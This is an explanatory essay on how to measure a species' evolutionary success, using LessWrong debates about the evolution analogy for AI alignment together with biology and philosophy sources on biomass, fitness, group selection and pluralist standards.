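The commenter who proposed *total body mass* as the measure cited the xkcd chart, in which cattle outweigh humans. Estimates of the difference vary. The chart shows 520 million tons of cattle and 358 million tons of people, a 45% lead for cattle, according to *Land Mammals* on explain xkcd, a reader-written guide to the comic. In the 2023 census, cattle lead by only about 8%. IEEE Spectrum's *Planet of the Cows* assumes an average of 400 kg per animal and estimates about 600 million tonnes of cattle, over 50% more than the census figure for people.

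Cattle are numerous because of farmers, so an animal can evidently top the mass ranking for reasons that have little to do with its own motives. Humans also rank high only among fairly large animals. Bacteria outweigh people by thousands to one, according to the hover text of xkcd's chart *Land Mammals*.

Cannell has suggested that biomass is a better measure than headcount because larger animals have more cells and so carry more copies of their genes. Another critic of the evolution analogy, a LessWrong writer called peralice, gives a good reason to reject this in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (January 2026). The word "gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of inheritance, and natural selection acts on units of inheritance. If selection favoured sheer quantities of DNA, animals would carry spare copies of their genome in every cell, which would be almost no burden to them. They generally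 make no more copies than they need, and human red blood cells eject their nuclei altogether. An elephant is therefore not fitter than a mouse because it has trillions more cells.

The commenter who proposed body mass also had an answer to falling birth rates. The world average was then 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 needed for a stable population. Where the rate is lower, groups that have more children will eventually replace those that have fewer. If 10% of a population averages three children per woman, the rest average 1.5, and children follow their parents' example, the large families double relative to the small ones each generation and become the majority in the fourth.

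This mechanism is real and could restore the link between motives and reproduction. But four generations take about a century, and children often don't follow their parents' example. Another commenter argued that culture changes birth rates faster than genes can respond, and that this can happen even in communities with strong traditions of large families.

A commenter on a January 2024 LessWrong post about trying to align humans with genetic fitness judges human success by ecological dominance. The commenter argues that, despite contraception, pornography and adoption, people dominate every land ecosystem except the ones they have set aside as parks, and have overfished many populations at sea to the point of collapse. The commenter adds that if humans were much better at spreading their genes, they might destroy the ecosystems they depend on.

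A reply suggested that population growth is slowing because humans have reached the limit of what their technology can support, as an invasive species does after its first explosion in numbers. That fits poorly with the fact that rich countries, where parents can most easily feed their children, generally have lower birth rates than poor ones. The point about ecosystems also concerns what would be good for the species as a whole, and selection would not necessarily restrain individuals for that purpose.

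peralice's own version relies on *people's wish for descendants like themselves*. Most people want a future with many people who resemble them in body and behaviour, peralice argues, and since passing on traits is what spreading genes amounts to, most people do want their genes to spread. Human drives that seem poorly suited to reproduction may even have helped, because they led to industry and with it a huge rise in population. A species more obsessed with babies might have ended up smaller.

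The claim about what people want is plausible but imprecise. Any future full of humans would satisfy a wish for people broadly like oneself, even if strangers had all the children, but a creature devoted to its own genes would care a great deal whose children they were. The claim about industry is harder to test. One commenter asked how anyone could measure it, and noted that the number of babies people have is easy to measure and falls well short of the maximum. peralice called it the most speculative argument in the post, but defended it by arguing that evolution could have given humans a stronger drive to reproduce and did not, which suggests that such a drive has disadvantages.

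peralice does not share Cannell's optimism about what this means for AI. The post rejects comparisons between evolution and AI training altogether, partly because researchers can now study AI systems directly, and peralice agrees to some extent with the warnings that the analogy usually supports.

Kaj Sotala makes a related case in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (November 2023). Sotala argues that selection gave humans a mixture of drives, only some of which concern children, and that people mostly still pursue that mixture. Someone who chooses friends and work over a family has "stayed loyal" to it. If that is correct, evolved motives have carried over well to modern life, and this would be true even if there were only a million people. Sotala's version doesn't require a measure of success, but it leaves out the claim that those motives still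 serve fitness.

### The missing ruins

Cannell's remaining argument is that if intelligence usually led species to stop breeding, there should be traces of earlier species that developed advanced cultures and then died out. He imagines intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly vanished, ruined elephant cities and a lost Atlantis built by whales. He knows of no such traces, so he concludes that this kind of failure is not common.

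Cannell looks to other species partly because human survival is weak evidence on its own. People can only ask the question if their species has lasted long enough. Even if 99 out of 100 intelligent species died out early, the members of the hundredth would look back on a history of success. He acknowledges this problem of *observer selection*. Ruins would help, because a surviving species could dig up the remains of those that failed.

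But the successes are missing too. If several earlier species had become as intelligent as humans and thrived, other animals would have cities today, or there would at least be abundant remains of them. There are no signs of either success or failure, and the simplest explanation is that no earlier species became that intelligent. If so, we can't use the record to estimate how often intelligent species stop breeding, because there would be no ruins whether the failure rate was 10% or 90%.

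The discussion under the essay raises the same possibility. One comment lists three explanations for the empty record:

- Intelligent species rarely stop breeding.
- They often do, but intelligence itself is rare.
- Intelligence usually carries a species beyond biology, so that the transition happens only once.

The commenter favours a combination of rare intelligence and a single transition. The rarity of intelligence has some independent support. In a 2020 paper, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and Bonsall inferred from the timing of major evolutionary transitions that intelligent life is rare.

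Cannell suggests in another footnote that observer selection might help his case. Successful civilizations may run many simulations of their own past, while extinct ones run none. Most people who seem to live at this point in history would then be in simulations run by a civilization that succeeded. This argument depends on such simulations existing in large numbers, which nobody has shown.

There are more human societies to study than intelligent species. A reader of the essay suggested that the Khmer and Mongol empires may be examples of civilizations that failed while the species survived, but did not establish that their motives caused the failures. Such cases fit Cannell's view that a large and varied population can survive local failures. The reader doubted that size and variety still protect the species as well in the atomic age, now that people live in something closer to a single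 global civilization.

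## The view that selection does not favour the dominance of species

TekhneMakre argues against Cannell that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to competing genes, and that a species' total population or biomass can rise or fall while this happens. If so, a population of eight billion people is not evidence that selection achieved anything in particular.

### A gene that spreads while its species shrinks

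In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, TekhneMakre explains the objection with two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but each copy also makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the opposite, making its carriers reproduce slightly less but every member slightly more. TekhneMakre concludes that A will spread to the whole species, even if this drives the species extinct, and that B will disappear. The harm from A falls equally on carriers and non-carriers, so it doesn't reduce the carriers' advantage over the rest.

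TekhneMakre gave no numbers, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose that carriers of A have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, that offspring always inherit their parent's version, and that the total population is

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.5p)

where p is the share of the population with A. The odds of A (carriers divided by non-carriers) then grow by a factor of 1.05 each generation. Going from a 1% share to a 99% share means going from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 99 to 1, a 9,801-fold increase. That takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 188 generations.

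| Generation | Share with A | Carriers | Non-carriers | Total population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| 49 | 10% | 95,000 | 855,000 | 950,000 |
| 94 | 50% | 375,000 | 375,000 | 750,000 |
| 139 | 90% | 495,000 | 55,000 | 550,000 |
| 188 | 99% | 499,950 | 5,050 | 505,000 |

The population falls by almost half. If each animal weighs 50 kg throughout, biomass falls in the same proportion, from 49,750 tonnes to 25,250.

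Suppose a species has 1,000,000 × (1 + 0.5q) members, where q is the share who carry gene B, and non-carriers have 5% more offspring than carriers. If 99% carry B at the start, the species has 1,495,000 members. After 188 generations, only 1% carry B, and the population has fallen to 1,005,000.

Selection does not always increase the number of copies of the gene it favours. Copies of A rose from 9,950 to 499,950 in this example only because the harm is moderate. If the total were 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.8p), the number of carriers would peak at 312,500, when A's share was 62.5%, and then fall towards 200,000 as A's share approached 100%, even though selection would favour A throughout the decline.

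Kaj Sotala gives a more realistic example from a biology textbook. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, so the tall plants take over. But trunks need a lot of resources to grow, and once every plant has one, they all shade each other, so they produce less fruit than the bushes did. Competition for food can have a similar effect in animals. *Causes of maladaptation* notes that selection sometimes favours individuals that consume more, which can degrade the local environment without making the species any more abundant.

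### When share and numbers rise together

TekhneMakre added the caveat that the example assumes the environment can support only a fixed number of organisms. While a species is below that limit, selection comes closer to increasing the number of gene copies, but the species soon reaches the limit.

*Noncovarying storage effect* distinguishes soft selection, in which an ecological limit fixes the total population and only the shares change, from hard selection, in which the total can change as well. Suppose 100 brown rabbits leave three young each and 100 white rabbits leave two. If there is room for all the young, the next generation has 300 brown rabbits and 200 white ones. If there is room for only 200, it has 120 brown and 80 white. The brown share rises from 50% to 60% in both cases.

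Room to grow is only part of the answer, because it also matters what a gene's carriers do to everyone else. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* presents a model by the geneticist Peter Smouse that follows shares and numbers together. In a simplified version, where crowding affects both types equally, the equations are:

dx/dt = x(r₁ − ax − by)

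dy/dt = y(r₂ − ax − by)

Here x is the number of carriers and y the number of non-carriers, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates without crowding. Each carrier reduces everyone's growth rate by a, and each non-carrier reduces it by b. Because the crowding terms are the same in both equations, the carriers' share rises whenever r₁ is greater than r₂, however large a is. But the final population depends on a, since carriers on their own settle at r₁/a and non-carriers at r₂/b.

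Suppose a population of non-carriers alone would settle at 1,000,000, and r₁ is 5% higher than r₂. The gene takes over in both of the following cases. If a carrier crowds the others no more than a non-carrier does, the population ends up at 1,050,000. If it crowds them 2.1 times as much, the population ends up at 500,000. TekhneMakre therefore concedes slightly too much in the caveat, because a gene like A gains share even while the population has room to grow, and slows the species' growth as it spreads.

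The case in which the population rises is an example of a more general rule. *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* describes a result by the biologist Brian Charlesworth for populations that settle at a stable size and in which crowding depends only on total numbers. In these populations, selection favours the type that can still replace itself at the highest density, so the population grows as that type takes over. The rule can fail if the population goes through cycles of boom and bust, or if the environment varies at random.

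Cannell's measure therefore has some basis in theory, but only for genes whose carriers don't gain at other people's expense. Humans probably have genes of both kinds. A gene for malaria resistance lets more people live in the same place, whereas a gene that made people more willing to seize their neighbours' land would mostly replace one family's children with another's.

### Whether a species can have fitness

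Sotala thinks it is a category mistake to ask whether humans as a species have high inclusive fitness. Fitness is a comparison between rival variants, and which one does better depends on the environment. Dark peppered moths did better than light ones when soot blackened English cities, and worse once the air was cleaner. People and chimpanzees are not rival variants. One could average the fitness of the members of a species, but Sotala, who is not a biologist, doubts that the result would be useful.

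The standard definitions of fitness mostly support this view. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring, from relative fitness, which tracks proportions. Each type's relative fitness is its absolute fitness divided by the population average, so the average relative fitness of any population is exactly 1. Average absolute fitness is also 1 in any population of constant size, if each parent is credited with half of each child. Eight billion people and 200,000 chimpanzees would therefore both average 1 on either measure if their numbers were steady.

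Even humans became dominant by growing, on average, only slightly faster than replacement for a long time. The human population grew from five million to eight billion, a 1,600-fold increase, over 10,000 years, or 400 generations of 25 years. That requires an average absolute fitness of only about 1.019, the 400th root of 1,600.

"Category mistake" is a little strong for absolute fitness, since one can sensibly ask which of two species is growing faster. But growth is different from size, and Smith and colleagues point out that every biological population eventually limits its own growth through crowding. Sotala's objection is correct for relative fitness, which, as Smith and colleagues also note, cannot be compared across populations.

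In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell challenged TekhneMakre to name a correct measure of evolutionary success on which humans score badly. Relative frequency cannot meet that challenge because it does not apply to the species as a whole. TekhneMakre's objection therefore undercuts Cannell's proof of human success but does not show that humans have failed.

### Genes that ruin their species

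A commenter on Cannell's essay thought the objection led to absurd results. A gene that cut a species from a million members to ten, but spread to all ten, would have a relative frequency of 100%, though most people would call it an evolutionary failure. If the species died out, the gene's relative frequency would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Cannell similarly replied that gene A might fail in the long run by being too successful.

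These are good reasons not to judge how well a species has done by its relative frequency, but TekhneMakre was describing what selection does. Selection has no foresight, so extinction in generation 300 cannot stop gene A from spreading in generation 100. Another participant said that a simulation or a convincing argument showing gene B becoming common would change their mind, which is a better test than whether the outcome looks like a failure.

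Biologists use both measures. According to *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, absolute fitness matters for questions about extinction, while relative fitness helps predict whether a new mutation will take over. Smith and colleagues say that models using only relative fitness have a serious weakness, because the modeller sets the population size separately and it never falls, however badly the organisms are doing.

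In the extreme case, a population adapts its way to extinction, which is called *evolutionary suicide*. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, lists several traits that selection may favour in individuals but that may raise a species' risk of extinction, including large bodies in mammals, self-fertilization in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. The evidence for evolutionary suicide is thin. It occurs in many ecological models, but *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* says that few researchers have looked for it in real populations. TekhneMakre's argument doesn't depend on it, because the two measures already differ when a gene spreads while shrinking its species by a tenth.

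Cannell thinks the danger of extinction creates pressure for protection at a higher level, and he cites as evidence organisms' defences against transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome) and retroviruses. But selection among genes can explain such defences too. One commenter considered gene drives, which are genes passed on to more than the usual half of offspring. The spread of a drive harms other genes in the same organism, so selection favours any gene that suppresses it. The defences would then evolve even if no species had ever died out for lack of them.

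### Selection between groups and between species

Cannell's strongest reply is that species replicate, as genes do. A species consists of many local groups that exchange only a few genes. A gene that spreads by harming its neighbours may take over one group and then disappear when that group dies out.

Gene B could still spread in the following case. In one group of 100 animals, 80% carry B, and in another group of 100, 20% do, so half of all the animals carry it. As before, non-carriers have 5% more offspring than carriers in the same group, and a group's size depends on its share of B.

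| | Size before | Share with B before | Size after | Share with B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 100 | 80% | 140 | 79.2% |
| Second group | 100 | 20% | 110 | 19.2% |
| Both together | 200 | 50% | 250 | 52.8% |

B's share falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more B grows faster. This rise cannot last if the groups stay as they are, because B's share keeps falling in both. It can continue if successful groups keep founding new ones and the groups keep differing in their share of B.

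The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) describes a real case of this in poultry breeding. Breeders had long tried to raise egg production in steps of about 1%, but progress stalled because the hens fought and many died. Breeders burned off the birds' beaks to limit the damage. When they instead bred from whole groups of hens that got along, egg-laying improved by up to 60% in six generations.

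The hens show that selection between groups can be powerful, but people decided which groups would breed. Biologists disagree about how often it matters in nature. The encyclopedia's entry, which clearly favours the researchers who study group selection, reports that field studies have found it much more common than biologists expected. *The Meaning of Death* gives the more traditional view that selection adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances, because competition between individuals usually destroys the benefits of cooperation.

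Even strong group selection would not act to increase a species' total population, because groups also compete for shares of it. A tribe's share falls if it doubles in size while its neighbours triple, and rises if it wipes them out, even if fewer people are alive afterwards.

Selection also acts between whole species, but it does not directly favour those with more individuals. Jablonski describes it as differences in how often species split into new ones and how often they die out. Large numbers presumably help a species avoid extinction, as a wide geographic range does. But *Homo sapiens* has so far produced no daughter species, and its closest relatives, including the Neanderthals, have died out. A few hundred thousand years is too short to judge a species by these measures, and nothing in the human record so far stands out as a success.

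Selection among species is also slow. Jablonski accepts that sorting among species is generally too slow to build a complex adaptation such as a wing, although it can affect how many species have wings. If a species lasts a million years and a generation takes 25 years, selection among individuals acts over 40,000 generations before selection among species acts once. The same reasoning applies to the human brain and its motives.

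TekhneMakre argues for this view by separating two processes. "General Evolution" is the tendency of any pattern that copies itself well to become common. A "Lineage Evolution" is the chain of selection that runs from the first life form through a species' ancestors to the species itself. TekhneMakre argues that nearly all the selection that designed humans occurred within their own lineage and favoured genes that became more common relative to their rivals. Cannell compares a species to a corporation, which pursues profit even though most of its innovation comes from internal competition. The comparison is weak because managers can reward the divisions that help the company as a whole, and a failing firm can go out of business within a few years. A species has no managers, and competition between species takes far longer.

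The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between whether a species, as a unit, can do better or worse in its environment, whether it has adaptations of its own, and who benefits from selection in the long run. People often confuse these questions. A species can take part in selection without having any adaptations at the species level. The entry mentions species or lineages as possible ultimate beneficiaries, but its author had found nobody who held that view. Richard Dawkins, the best-known writer on the subject, says the ultimate beneficiaries are genes.

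TekhneMakre also accuses Cannell of choosing the target after seeing the result. If someone can pick out any extreme outcome of a search and call it the target afterwards, every search counts as a success. Cannell answers that extinction would count as failure on his view. That is a fair answer to the charge that nothing could prove him wrong, but it doesn't show that large populations were the target of selection.

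By the end of the exchange, TekhneMakre had given up one part of the original position and no longer thought it made sense to call humans "misaligned" with evolution. That would require evolution to have a utility function, a ranking of possible long-run futures, and TekhneMakre now thinks no form of evolution has one. Cannell disagrees because he considers evolution's utility function to be the direction in which selection pushes a population. In the two-gene example, that direction is towards more of gene A, whatever happens to the size of the species.

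## The view that evolutionary success has no single measure

Cannell and TekhneMakre both argue from how evolution works. Some philosophers and biologists doubt that such evidence could ever settle whether a species is a success, because "success" is partly a value judgement. Biologists can measure a species' population, biomass and age, but someone still has to decide which of these matters.

### Success and dominance among insects

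The biologist E. O. Wilson did not go that far, but he saw that people were using one word for two things. In *Success and Dominance in Ecosystems* (1990), he defined success as how long a clade (a species together with its descendants) lasts, and dominance as abundance combined with control over biomass and energy.

In the book's opening pages, Wilson describes walking through a Finnish forest and struggling to find more than a few square metres without ants. He guessed that they made up at least 10% of the animal biomass there. In a rainforest near Manaus in Brazil, two other researchers found that ants and termites made up almost 30% of it. Wilson estimated that social insects, which are only 2% of known insect species, make up more than half the weight of all insects. He admitted that few people had taken measurements and that he was relying partly on his own impressions.

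Ants first appeared about 140 to 160 million years ago but seem to have been fairly rare for most of their history, and may have reached their present abundance only 50 million years ago. By Wilson's definitions, they were a success for some 90 million years before they were dominant. Humans have become dominant before lasting long enough to count as a success. The 95% figure is good evidence of their dominance, but *Homo sapiens* is only a few hundred thousand years old, and Wilson (2016) says in *E.O. Wilson on mammalian evolution* that mammal species tend not to last as long as ants or trees.

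Even measuring success by longevity requires choosing where a clade begins. Every living species descends from the first living things, so humans, ants and horseshoe crabs are equally successful if we start counting there, but humans are far behind if we start with the first *Homo sapiens*.

In a passage that the philosophers Hugh Desmond and Grant Ramsey quote in their *Introduction* to the essay collection *Human Success* (2023), Wilson called "success" and "dominance" "risky words to use in biology" because they carry so much Western cultural history. He kept them because he thought there was "real biology in the distinction" and that nobody would welcome invented replacements. He also remarked that people sometimes use them interchangeably, and he came close to doing so himself. Straight after estimating the social insects' share of insect biomass, he concluded that social life had been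 "enormously successful", although by his own definitions the estimate shows dominance.

### Where a standard could come from

In *Evolutionary Success*, a chapter of the same collection, Daniel McShea (2023) argues that calling a species successful relies on some standard of value. He takes a list of six possible sources for such a standard from the political philosopher Robert McShea.

| Source of the standard | A species is successful if… | Daniel McShea's assessment |
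|---|---|---|
| God | God prefers it | People have no reliable way of learning what God prefers |
| Reason | logic requires us to value it | No value follows logically from facts alone |
| Nature | nature values it | Nature has no values, and everything that happens is equally natural |
| The individual | I say so | Everyone may have a different standard and change it at will |
| Culture | my culture values it | Other cultures may value the opposite, and are right by their own standards |
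| Human nature | people in general approve of it | Usable, though it is hard to say exactly what people share |

An objection to this reasoning comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Even if humans and their animals outweigh wild mammals by seventeen to one, it does not follow that this is good or that it is a success.

The human-nature standard relies on feelings that people share despite their cultural differences. An outsider may be baffled by a crowd saluting a flag, but other occasions in the outsider's own culture will produce the same feeling of common heritage. McShea thinks people everywhere also respond similarly to loyalty, cheating, insults and threats. The standard applies only to humans. McShea notes that black widow spiders, if they could make value judgements, would disagree with us about how to treat a mate.

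McShea also keeps a modified version of the nature standard, in which nature metaphorically "values" whatever the evolutionary process supports or promotes. Cannell's concept of evolution's utility function, meaning the direction in which selection pushes a population, fits this version.

McShea argues that judging evolutionary success requires a standard beyond winning the evolutionary contest. Even in tennis, people admire players for sportsmanship or for their influence on the game as well as for winning. A biologist who means only that something tends to increase can use the neutral word "trend". And most people would hesitate to praise a species that spread by stripping its environment and destroying its competitors, even though evolution had favoured it.

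His other answer, which bears directly on the dispute between Cannell and TekhneMakre, is that selection is not the only thing that gives evolution a direction. Even without selection, accidents would accumulate, causing lineages to diverge and the parts of an organism to become more varied. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon call this tendency towards diversity and complexity the *zero-force evolutionary law*. If they are right, even a complete account of selection would leave out some of what evolution favours.

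McShea lists more than fifteen variables that researchers have said increase over the history of life, including intelligence, diversity and ecological dominance. Researchers have measured a trend across all life and its whole history for only three of them: body size, the number of levels of organization (cells within bodies within colonies, for example), and the rate at which energy flows through each gram of matter. Population size and geographic range are not on the list, though McShea names them among other things evolution might favour. A species may do very well on one variable, moderately on another and badly on the rest, and McShea thinks an overall score is unlikely because nobody has a formula for weighting the variables.

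An observed trend doesn't prove that anything is promoting it. Share prices could in principle rise for ninety years by luck. Records are especially poor evidence, because the highest value tends to be more extreme when there are more groups to compare, even if nothing pushes the groups in that direction. There are thousands of mammal species, and one of them has to have the largest total biomass. Human population growth was not luck, since farming and medicine plainly contributed to it. But showing that evolution in general promotes large populations would require a pattern across many species, which a single record holder can't provide.

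### Changing the standard midway

McShea warns that people often switch standards of success without noticing. In his main example, someone defines success as population growth and shows that humans have succeeded for most of their history. When humans later start to limit their numbers, the same person counts effective population control as further evidence of success.

By the original standard, population control is a failure. It looks like a success only because the speaker has switched to the human-nature standard, which judges by plentiful resources and happiness. McShea objects to switching between the standards, not to either standard or either conclusion. Someone who switches can count both a rising and a falling population as success, and then almost nothing would count as failure.

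A person can praise both growth and restraint without making this mistake. Suppose that without population control there would be 12 billion people for a century, followed by a collapse to 2 billion for the next 900 years. With control there would be 6 billion for the whole millennium.

| | People alive during the first century | Total years of human life over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Without control | 12 billion | 3,000 billion |
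| With control | 6 billion | 6,000 billion |

Someone who has always measured success by the total years of human life can consistently favour control without mentioning happiness. The commenter who said that humans might destroy their ecosystems if they were much better at spreading their genes could defend the remark this way. But the person must adopt this standard before the birth rate falls. Someone who starts by counting the people alive and switches to the thousand-year total only when that number drops has changed the measure, even though both are the kind of measure nature might "value".

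McShea also argues that success by one kind of standard is not evidence of success by another. Population growth, for example, does not show that people are happy. Such standards are logically independent, but they can still be correlated, as height and weight are. Cannell compares what human brains want with what serves genetic fitness and claims that the two have been correlated. McShea's argument doesn't refute this claim, but it means that Cannell needs evidence for the correlation beyond calling both things "success".

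### Many measures and many goals

Desmond noted in *Environment and Success in Human Evolution* (2019), the abstract of a talk, that some scientists and philosophers are reluctant to call any species a success. Desmond and Ramsey, however, accept that the word can be shorthand for a neutral measurement, such as range, population size or the share of an ecosystem's production that a species consumes. Different species then succeed in different ways. Tardigrades, which are tiny eight-legged animals, are very numerous and widespread without competing with people.

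But the editors think that the word "success" always implies more than that. A successful life may be a good life, or it may be the life of someone who sacrificed friends and family for money and status. They compare humanity to a burger chain that has found a winning formula and opened everywhere. Just as the chain's expansion puts family restaurants out of business, human expansion has disrupted ecosystems and reduced the variety of other species. Readers therefore cannot always tell whether a writer who calls humans successful is admiring their power, approving of how they live or just reporting a number.

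Desmond and Ramsey see a resemblance between evolutionary success and the older idea of evolutionary progress. Darwin worried in an 1854 letter that talk of "higher" and "lower" animals came from an unavoidable wish to compare them all with humans. Success is easier to measure than progress, and calling one species more successful than another does not mean it is more advanced. Still, older textbooks used the terms "Age of Reptiles" and "Age of Mammals" for successive periods, which can easily lead readers to think the later group was better.

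In the collection's last chapter, *Future Human Success*, Desmond (2023) gives two reasons why population size and ecological dominance cannot define human success. First, neither can increase forever, and beyond some point more of either now means less later. Second, people also care about other things. Most would not want a vast population of miserable people, and many value other species for their own sake. As evidence of strain, Desmond cites a study in which the human share of each year's new plant growth rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005, but notes that economic output rose 17-fold in the same period, so future growth may not require a matching increase in the share.

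The sustainability argument shows less than Desmond suggests. He says it makes this notion of success "not entirely consistent", but a measure can rise and then fall without being inconsistent. It only needs a stated period, as in the population example. The argument about what people care about judges one kind of standard by another. Desmond does this openly because he is asking what humans should aim for, and human values are the right test for that question, though they are irrelevant to what evolution promotes.

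Marion Hourdequin, who wrote the collection's chapter on pluralism, opposes turning success into a purely scientific concept. In Desmond and Ramsey's summary, she wants to keep several concepts of success because people have several goals, and she illustrates this with the Anthropocene, the present period in which human activity affects the whole planet. In her view, even the persistence of a lineage has several valid criteria. One person might count humans as persisting if a few thousand survived somewhere, while another might require that billions survive in decent conditions, or that other species survive with them.

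Hourdequin's pluralism goes further than McShea's. McShea thinks an investigator should pick one source of value and stay with it, even if this yields several measures that conflict. Hourdequin thinks the variety of goals is a reason not to settle on one concept. McShea's rule is better within a single argument, because it prevents the switch from growth to population control. Hourdequin's position is more realistic for a whole society, where people want different things from the future.

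Andrew Buskell, in a review titled *Human Success*, admires the collection but finds McShea's human-nature standard hard to use. Researchers would have to test or ask people to learn what they generally approve of, and everyone they could ask has grown up in some culture. Buskell also imagines a warlike culture that exterminates all the others, leaving only its own members to judge what they had done, and they would presumably approve.

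McShea's answer to the imagined case is that approval taught by one culture is not the same as approval rooted in human nature. But this requires telling the two apart, so it is only as good as his answer to the first objection. Comparing cultures would help, but only while many cultures exist. Buskell does not criticize the metaphorical nature standard, which is the closest to the dominance argument.

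He also argues that success is relative to a *contrast class*, the group with which one compares the species, and this point does affect that argument. Cannell compares humans with other great apes. Susan Antón, another contributor, thinks primates are the wrong comparison, because human ancestors left the typical primate way of life nearly two million years ago. She would compare humans with their extinct relatives, especially *Homo erectus*, and Buskell agrees that this makes human success look less remarkable. Even with a single measure, then, how successful humans appear can depend on the species they are compared with.

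### Choosing a measure for one question

The best reply to all this is that scientists often measure vague things. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called evolutionary progress a "noxious, culturally embedded, untestable, nonoperational, intractable idea", and McShea suspects that he would have said the same of success. But McShea points out that psychologists have found ways to measure happiness, and biologists have found ways to measure complexity, by choosing something definite to count. Scientists can likewise choose one measure for one question without claiming to measure success itself. Greenspoon and colleagues did this when they used biomass as a benchmark for trends in wildlife. A biologist assessing whether a species is likely to die out can look at its numbers and range without calling the result success.

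The reply is also compatible with part of Cannell's case. A pluralist has no reason to object when he asks whether intelligence led humans to extinction, because he has named his measure and said what would count as failure. His claim that humans are probably the most successful mammal species ever is easier to challenge, because he would have to say which measure he means and why it is the one that matters. Biomass is a sensible way to compare how much room people and wildlife take up, but it may not be the right way to judge whether human motives still work as selection shaped them to.

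People often say that humans are successful "by any reasonable measure". If success has no single measure, this is true only if humans do well on every reasonable one. They do well on numbers, total weight and range, but it is too early to judge them on Wilson's measure, the survival of a lineage over millions of years. A speaker can hide such gaps by treating any measure on which humans have not done well as unreasonable. The claim that humans have failed by evolution's standard is also weak, because it assumes that there is only one standard.

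Pluralism does allow some overall comparisons. If one species is ahead of another on every proposed measure, it doesn't matter which measure is best. Humans come close to this when compared with chimpanzees. They are ahead by a factor of tens of thousands in numbers and total weight, they have a far wider range, and the two lineages have lasted equally long since they separated. But the chimpanzees' side of the split has two living species, chimpanzees and bonobos, while the human side has one. Most people would say that one extra species counts for little against eight billion individuals, but that is a judgement about how to weigh the measures, and a biologist who focuses on the formation and extinction of species could reasonably disagree.

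## Whether numbers, weight, energy or range is the better yardstick

Humans are ahead of chimpanzees on almost every proposed measure, so the choice of yardstick hardly affects that comparison. It matters much more when bacteria, plants and insects are included. In 2024 a writer on LessWrong considered the obvious measures and found none on which humans ranked first. *Pelagibacter communis*, an ocean bacterium with about 10²⁸ cells, ranks first by number of individuals, and trees rank first by weight. Algae and grasses rank first by the energy that flows through living bodies, because animals have to eat plants or each other and much of the energy is lost at each step. The writer suspected that humans would rank first on some other measure, and a commenter suggested the total energy a species controls, including fuel and electricity.

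Almost any species could come first if there were enough yardsticks. The dominance argument needs one connected with what evolution favours, such as the number of gene copies, which is Cannell's own example. One simple test of the other yardsticks is to ask whether they can rise while the number of gene copies stays the same.

| Yardstick | First place | Humans | Can it rise with no new gene copies? |
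|---|---|---|---|
| Number of individuals | *Pelagibacter*, about 10²⁸ cells | 8 billion | No |
| Weight | Trees, about 60% of all living matter | About 0.01% | Yes, if bodies grow |
| Energy flowing through living bodies | Algae and grasses | A small share | Yes, if individuals eat more |
| Energy controlled, including fuel and electricity | Humans | First | Yes, if people burn more fuel |
| Energy passed on to surviving young, per gram of parent | Supposedly a tie, at about 22.4 kJ | About the same as other species | Yes, if the young grow heavier than their parents |
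| Weight moved, multiplied by distance | Sea animals, mostly fish | First on land | Yes, if people travel farther |
| Geographic range | Probably ocean microbes | Among the widest of land animals | Yes, if the same population spreads out |

A yardstick that fails this check may still be useful for something else. Range, for example, is a poor measure of gene copies but a good indicator of a species' chances of survival.

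### Numbers and the advantage of being small

Headcount is most closely tied to gene copies, because each additional child adds two copies of most genes. That makes it suitable for comparing humans with other apes.

Across all of life, however, a headcount mostly shows which organisms are small. *Pelagibacter* outnumbers people by more than a billion billion to one. Even if we count cells instead of individuals, it outnumbers us by about 40,000 to one, since humanity has about 2.4 × 10²³ cells at roughly 30 trillion per person.

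Tekwa, Catalano and colleagues (2023), in *The sizes of life*, matched biomass estimates for every major group of free-living organisms with the body sizes in each group to measure how strongly numbers depend on size. On average, when body size increases tenfold, the number of individuals falls about eightfold and total weight rises by only about a fifth. Measuring by weight therefore removes most of the advantage that small organisms have in a count.

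Measuring by weight does not remove every effect of size. Tekwa and colleagues found that the trend in total weight across body sizes fits the data only moderately well, and that two peaks, one at the size of bacteria and one at the size of large trees, describe the pattern better. Organisms at either peak have at least ten times the total weight of those of intermediate size. The estimates for small organisms are uncertain by about a factor of a hundred.

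Although *Pelagibacter* is the most numerous organism on Earth, it may weigh either more or less in total than humanity, depending on the size of its average cell. The smallest cells that Tekwa and colleagues list for it, under its older name *Pelagibacter ubique*, each contain 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ grams of carbon. At that size, 10²⁸ cells would hold 5.5 million tonnes of carbon, less than a tenth of what humanity holds. If the average cell were as large as a typical marine bacterium, the total would be about 130 million tonnes, more than twice humanity's.

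Counting also requires deciding what an individual is. A grove of aspens can grow from a single root system, so a biologist could count it as one plant or as thousands of trees, but its weight is the same either way. The LessWrong writer preferred weight to numbers partly for this reason.

### Weight and what it adds up

Humans are a very small part of life by weight. Our World in Data's *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life* puts plants at 82% of all biomass, bacteria at 13% and animals at 0.4%. It would take about 70 trillion people to weigh as much as everything alive today.

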